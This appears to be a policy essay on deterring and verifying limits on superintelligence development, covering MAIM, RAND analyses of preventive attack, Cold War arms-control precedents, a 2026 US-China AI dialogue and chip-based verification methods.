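### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would sabotage a state's attempt to build a superintelligence rather than wait to see whether their nuclear weapons still work, and they think this would be fairly easy. A state that controlled a superintelligence would have the others at its mercy, and losing control of it would endanger everybody, so rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case. Each state would therefore expect rivals to disable any bid for dominance, and would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction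 of the Cold War, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

Their ladder of measures has five steps:

1. Spying on the rival's project.
2. Secretly interfering with its training or equipment.
3. Openly attacking its data centres or their power supply by computer.
4. Physically attacking the same targets.
5. Threatening things that have nothing to do with AI, or starting a wider conflict.

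They think the fourth step would probably be unnecessary. They estimate that if a state buried its computers to protect them, construction would take three to five times as long as usual and the total cost would rise to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't think the standoff would remain stable without further measures. Governments would have to make the steps of escalation clear to each other, so that neither side mistook a limited attack for the start of a war, and build large data centres far from cities. They could allow inspections to show which projects were harmless, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site was obeying the rules. They could also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Hendrycks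 and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for better verification, and don't want it to last for decades.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence because a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, whereas a state with hidden submarines can retaliate after an attack. The state relying on sabotage must therefore notice the danger while it can still do something about it. If American research ran ten times as fast and Chinese research didn't speed up, every month that China hesitated would widen the gap by nine months of progress at the old pace.

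MAIM therefore depends on how close the rivals are and how quickly that could change. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its independence and has little reason to attack. If American AI improves too suddenly, China may find out too late. MAIM makes most sense when the gap is small but one side is about to widen it over months or a few years.

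A state can sabotage an AI project without having good AI of its own. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American project, because Russia can't hope to compete. Russia also has no comparable project that the United States could threaten in return. If China, a close rival, sabotaged American research while continuing its own, Washington would probably see this as an attempt to overtake it and hit back. China would have a better chance of getting a deal if it slowed its own research too.

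### What critics say, and the replies

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the proposal into three claims and gives a personal probability for each, assuming the previous claims are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China then attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
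| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one person's guesses, and raising each by 15 percentage points would nearly double the result, to 48%. Delaney also collects the main criticisms of MAIM and the best replies, including replies by Hendrycks and a colleague.

The most basic criticism is that nobody can tell when to attack. Everyone would notice a nuclear strike, but AI improves gradually, so a leader could advance in steps that each seem too small to justify sabotage.

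One reply is that vague threats can deter. NATO doesn't announce exactly which incursion would make it shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia still has to be careful. The comparison seems weak, because Russia gains little from an incursion, while a state that believed in superintelligence would expect to gain enormously from building it. Another reply is that a state could begin with mild sabotage and let its rival work out where the line was. But Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks partly because the victim may mistake them for ordinary faults, and a victim who does so hasn't been warned.

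A leader might spread its training across many sites or move it underground to protect it from sabotage. Defenders of MAIM reply that most computing power is still in a small number of large data centres, and that moving it would give the rival time to catch up. This reply will become weaker if better methods let companies train powerful models on less hardware.

China might fear that an attack on American soil would start a war. Data centres also serve the economy and the armed forces, so Washington might think an attack was meant to do more than slow down AI. Supporters answer that a state would start with less severe actions, which would leave time to negotiate. However, Washington might not believe that China would go further, since China has issued many "final warnings" and done little afterwards.

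If China could keep stealing the best American models, the United States would never get far enough ahead to be worth sabotaging. Defenders of MAIM reply that China has less computing power, so it might still fall behind even with the same models. That is plausible, because researchers need chips to run a stolen model and test the ideas it produces.

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their models from theft by terrorists and small hostile states, but MAIM requires that rival great powers can spy on the same companies and interfere with their work. It's hard to see how a company could let Chinese intelligence into its systems while keeping everyone else out. Delaney accepts that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity.

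### RAND's work on preventive attack

MAIM assumes that the attacker would be the state that is behind. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which began as a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, reaches a somewhat different conclusion. It examines four things that might affect a leader's decision to attack: how the leader expects power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. It then applies these to three scenarios.

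They judged that war was unlikely overall, but that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This fits the earlier example of a temporary speed-up. A state with a 34-month lead that will disappear within months has an advantage and a reason to use it quickly, while its rival is at its weakest. They based this judgment on a framework, since no state has ever had such a monopoly.

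The report, as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, says an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be rapid and the first state's lead will last. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for experts, because convincing governments that powerful AI will transform the world may also make an attack more likely.

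RAND also runs Day After AGI exercises to find out how the United States should prepare for advanced AI and respond to it. As *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes, participants face an imaginary crisis that threatens American national or economic security and marks a step towards a world transformed by AI. They work out what the crisis means in a meeting led by someone playing the national security adviser. People may act more boldly in a game than they would in office.

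Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance to strike first to the model makes the rivalry worse. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough to deter rivals, but in this model both sides carry it out and end up poorer. The result depends on the payoffs, and Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma shows how different payoffs could make restraint possible.

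RAND's preventive-attack report recommends making attacks harder by spreading AI development across several well-protected data centres, so that no single site is essential. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI weapons. Their strategy draws on developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable, and involves neither winning the race nor slowing it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, warns that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared subjugation, and proposes an approach based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

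Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree not to fortify data centres, which is nearly the opposite of protecting them. The nuclear comparison only partly supports RAND. Protecting missiles reassures a state that it can retaliate, which its rival can accept, but protecting data centres may also help a state extend its lead, which is what its rival fears. Better protection would be less alarming if the rivals had already agreed on what they could do inside the data centres.

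## Whether near-equal rivals can agree on limits

Rivals have tried to agree on limits since the first year after Hiroshima. The first offer came from a state with a monopoly, and later offers came from states that were nearly equal.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, Truman's representative at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up.

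Baruch's plan built on a report by an American committee, written mainly by Oppenheimer. The committee thought inspections alone would fail, because the same mines and plants can supply both power stations and bombs. It proposed that an international authority own or manage all the world's uranium and every plant that could make bomb material. Any country found running such a plant by itself would then clearly be cheating. Baruch added that violators must face swift punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the authority was working.

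Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay. In 1947 Moscow also offered periodic inspections, but mainly of plants that governments had declared, so a secret plant could have escaped inspection. The commission endorsed Baruch's approach at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

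Each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners its uranium and halted its programme while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have lost its bombs if Gromyko's plan had collapsed halfway, but it would have kept the factories and scientists to make more. The Americans could probably have recovered faster, but Truman told Baruch not to throw away the gun until he was sure nobody else could arm.

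Other obstacles might have defeated the Baruch Plan even so. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union was three years from its first test when Baruch presented the plan. Most members of the United Nations then sided with Washington, so Moscow believed the United States would control an authority without a veto. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan.

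### Several warheads on one missile

When the two superpowers began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in November 1969, their forces were roughly equal overall, but the United States led in an important technology, multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which it had tested the year before. MIRVs allow one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Their official purpose was to overwhelm the missile defence that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

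The talks opened seven months before the first American MIRVs entered service, so a ban was still possible. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a joint freeze on new strategic weapons. American negotiators then proposed to ban testing and deployment of MIRVs but not production, and asked for inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. The American proposal would have stopped the Soviets from testing MIRVs, which the Americans had already done, while the Soviet proposal would have let the Soviets catch up. Neither government tried very hard to compromise.

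The agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in 1973 and deployed them by 1975, in each case about five years after the United States. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations for President Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about a world in which both sides had MIRVs.

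If one warhead destroys a silo with probability *p*, two independent warheads destroy it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 0.7, the two together have a 91% chance of destroying it. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and the attacker aims two warheads at every silo it can.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Silos destroyed | Missiles the attacker keeps | Missiles the victim keeps |
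|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 455 | 0 | 545 |
| 3 | 667 | 910 | 333 | 90 |
| 10 | 200 | 910 | 800 | 90 |

When two equal missile forces carry one warhead per missile, an attacker uses up its whole force and leaves the victim with more than half of its own. If each missile carries three or more warheads, whoever fires first gains a large advantage.

The value of *p* depends mostly on accuracy. A standard approximation is

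*p* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/*C*)²),

where *R* is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and *C* is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. If *R* and *C* are equal, *p* is 50%. Making the warhead twice as powerful increases *R* by about 26% and raises *p* to 67%. Making it twice as accurate raises *p* to 94%. Guidance improved steadily in the 1970s, and no treaty limited it.

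By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, its largest missiles, with up to ten warheads each. These alone could have sent nearly three warheads to each of the 1,054 American silos. American missiles also became accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos, and the Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on land, while the United States kept about half at sea. The United States, which had been ahead, may therefore have ended up less exposed than its rival, but its land-based missiles were much less safe than before.

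Neither side could have disarmed the other, because submarines would have survived. If two warheads were aimed at the same silo, the explosion of the first might have destroyed the second before it arrived. The side under attack might also have launched its missiles before the attacking ones landed. That possibility made an attack less attractive but increased the danger from a false alarm.

Removing MIRVs proved harder than preventing them would have been. A 1993 treaty would have banned them on land-based missiles but never took effect. The United States removed the extra warheads from the last of its land-based missiles that carried them in 2014, but Russia still has many missiles with several warheads.

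### Two other agreements of 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on the day they froze their launchers. It allowed each country two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The two countries were close in missile defence, since neither could protect its whole territory. Both could also see that adding warheads was cheaper than adding interceptors to stop them. In 1969 the American Senate had split 50–50 over whether to go ahead with the country's own system.

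Compliance with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was fairly easy to check, because a nationwide missile defence needs huge radars that take years to build and that satellites can photograph. The treaty prohibited interference with those satellites. In 1983 the United States detected a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a part of Siberia where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the violation until 1989 and then agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

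The ABM Treaty did not lead to an agreement limiting MIRVs. It removed the main public reason for them, since there would be no large Soviet defence to overwhelm, but the United States kept deploying them.

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its programme. The Soviet Union signed, and within two years it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly worked on weapons. After anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected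 in 1989.

Inspections might not have caught a secret biological weapons programme, because a fermenter that grows anthrax for a weapon can also make vaccine, and a laboratory can clean the fermenter quickly. Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, saying it would expose commercial secrets without stopping cheating.

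| Proposal | How close the parties were | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | One had the bomb, the other was three years away | International ownership of mines and plants | Never adopted |
| Ban on MIRVs, 1970 | The United States was about five years ahead | Observing flight tests, with inspections disputed | Never adopted |
| Missile defence treaty, 1972 | Roughly equal | Satellites | Lasted 30 years, with one admitted violation |
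| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | One had stopped, the other had a large programme | None | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |

These cases suggest that an agreement is harder to sign when one state has a large lead, and harder to keep when nobody can check compliance, but four cases are too few to establish either point. The missile defence treaty may also have succeeded because it limited something that neither government was sure it wanted.

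### Paying a rival with knowledge

A leader could also offer the laggard something in return for staying out of the race. In a 2022 draft, Stafford and Trager worked out when offering knowledge would be enough.

In the model, two states do research, which costs money and doesn't always succeed. Each ordinary discovery brings in income from then on. The states split that income if both have the discovery; otherwise the leader keeps it all. Any discovery could be the decisive one, which ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

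Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both resume racing permanently. The leader gains a certain victory, the laggard gets knowledge without doing the research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

The leader's interest in the deal falls as the gap grows, because a distant laggard is little threat. The laggard's interest rises, because it has less chance of winning by itself. In Stafford and Trager's worked example, a discovery has a 10% chance of being the decisive one, and the deal works out like this:

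- If the gap is one discovery, the laggard prefers to race.
- If the gap is two, both states keep the deal.
- If the gap is three or more, the leader prefers to race.

In this example, a bigger final prize makes agreement possible. When losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 4 in every later period, the deal holds at a gap of two. When losing lowers it by only 1, the leader isn't worried enough about a race to share anything, so no deal holds at any gap. A deal also fails at every gap if the payoff from *ordinary* discoveries is too large, because the leader then wants to keep them for itself and the laggard wants to make its own.

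If ordinary discoveries are worth very little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being paid.

A leader can secure an agreement not to race by sharing knowledge, even where offering money would fail. If the leader paid cash, the gap would keep growing until the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal at the start. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to start racing again, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep the deal.

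In the model, a deal doesn't always require good inspections either. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret and is caught only if it causes an accident or openly uses what it found. The deal still holds for some parameter values, for instance if the decisive discovery is probably far off or accidents are very harmful.

Stafford and Trager offer the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a real example. By the end of 1966 the superpowers had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but many states without such weapons objected to a treaty that gave them nothing in return. The final text promised these states help with peaceful nuclear technology. Nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build a bomb have done so.

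The example has weaknesses, some of which the draft acknowledges. One historian denies that the United States was committed to any such trade when it ratified the treaty. Some studies have found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek the bomb. Many states did without it partly because they had security guarantees. The two superpowers were also asking much weaker countries, not each other, to hold back.

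The model rules out a deal when ordinary advances in a technology are very profitable, as they already are for AI companies. The deal also depends on sharing, but the United States is withholding chips from China. And the trailing state in the model accepts second place forever, which Salib thinks China would never do. A narrower exchange, limited to ways of testing models and keeping them under control, would require the leader to give up less, but it would also give China less reason to hold back.

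### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, a much smaller step than agreeing to limits. The talks left out chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion in that round of trade talks as the two countries' first dialogue on the subject (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

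President Trump then received President Xi Jinping in Washington. When the summit ended on 25 September there was no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. Late that night the White House published a list of outcomes, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They contain the same two steps:

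- a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one;
- a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text uses the term "AI".

Neither the United States nor China has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each government would tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A channel also helps only if both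 sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though China's account gave few details. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes bold joint action very difficult.

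In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the planned dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest form of knowledge sharing, without requiring restraint in return. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

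The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and "no major military operation" should begin without a human.

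The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last would allow a general to approve an offensive and leave every later decision to machines.

China's official account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but doesn't mention military AI or the incident channel. By contrast, after Xi met President Biden in November 2024, both governments published accounts making the same narrower point that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

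Bessent said that competition wouldn't affect the understanding, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the Shenzhen meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

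In early December it was still unclear what the November dialogue had produced or whether the incident channel was running. None of the announced steps limits how capable a model may be, how much computing power a company may use to train it, or how AI may be used to improve AI, and none provides for inspections. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Counting chips

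To verify a treaty limiting frontier AI, inspectors would have to know how many advanced chips each country had, where they were, and what the largest clusters were used for.

The most advanced chips should be easier to count than germs, because few factories can make them. Factories could record each chip's serial number, and inspectors could later check that the chip was where its owner said. Satellites can already find the largest data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines.

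Nobody has shown that outsiders can count a country's whole stock of chips. Estimates of chip smuggling into China in 2024 differ more than tenfold, and foreigners can only estimate how many chips Chinese factories make. A treaty would give inspectors better access than export officials have, but the inspectors would first have to find chips that their owners had spent years hiding.

A fairly small number of hidden chips could undermine a limit on AI training. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then need roughly 32,000 H100s for 90 days. If better methods cut the requirement by a factor of four each year, 8,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time a year later, and 2,000 could the year after that, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3. A fixed limit on computing power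 would soon allow much more capable models, and a limit that fell every year would require inspectors to find smaller and smaller sites.

### Watching what the chips do

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check training runs on chips they know about. Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, read the fingerprints, and rerun small parts of the training to check the record.

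Random checks can detect even small violations. If a country uses 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 declared chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of those used. But this method cannot find chips that the country never declared.

Researchers have tested parts of this on small language models. No pair of rival states has tried it on a frontier model, and some problems get worse at that scale. The same calculation on different chips can give slightly different results, so inspectors must decide how large a difference to accept. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of a model answering questions and attempting tasks, which looks much like serving customers. A rule that covered only large training runs could miss much of the work companies now do to improve their models.

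### Devices inside the chip

Chips could also report information about themselves, most simply their location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message, and the delay before the reply arrives shows how far away the chip could be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia developed optional software of this kind in 2025. It could help to catch smugglers, but it doesn't show what a chip is computing.

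Some chips can already sign a statement about which software they are running, using a secret key stored in the hardware. Cloud companies use such statements to reassure customers. If a treaty relied on them, they would have to withstand tampering by a government that had the chips in its own building, good engineers and plenty of time. In October 2025 researchers showed that they could steal the keys from several widely used secure processors, and so fake the statements, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Better seals and tamper-proof casings might fix this, but nobody has shown that they work against a determined state.

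More ambitious designs would let a chip join a large cluster only with a licence that both governments had approved. These are still mostly proposals, and they would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

Secrecy also makes agreement harder, because a developer won't let a rival's inspectors read its model's parameters. A 1991 arms control treaty offers an encouraging precedent. It let American and Soviet inspectors count the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the design. The lack of such inspections had helped to prevent a ban on MIRVs, but the treaty came more than twenty years after the first MIRV test. An equivalent for AI would confirm the size and purpose of a training run without revealing the model.

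None of these tools would help much with the Shenzhen understanding. A weapon that needs a human's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could remove the requirement just before a war by changing the weapon's software. That may not matter much for nuclear weapons, because every government has its own reasons to want a person in charge of the launch. Governments have much less reason to require approval for a drone that has lost its radio link to its operator, because waiting for permission could mean losing the battle.
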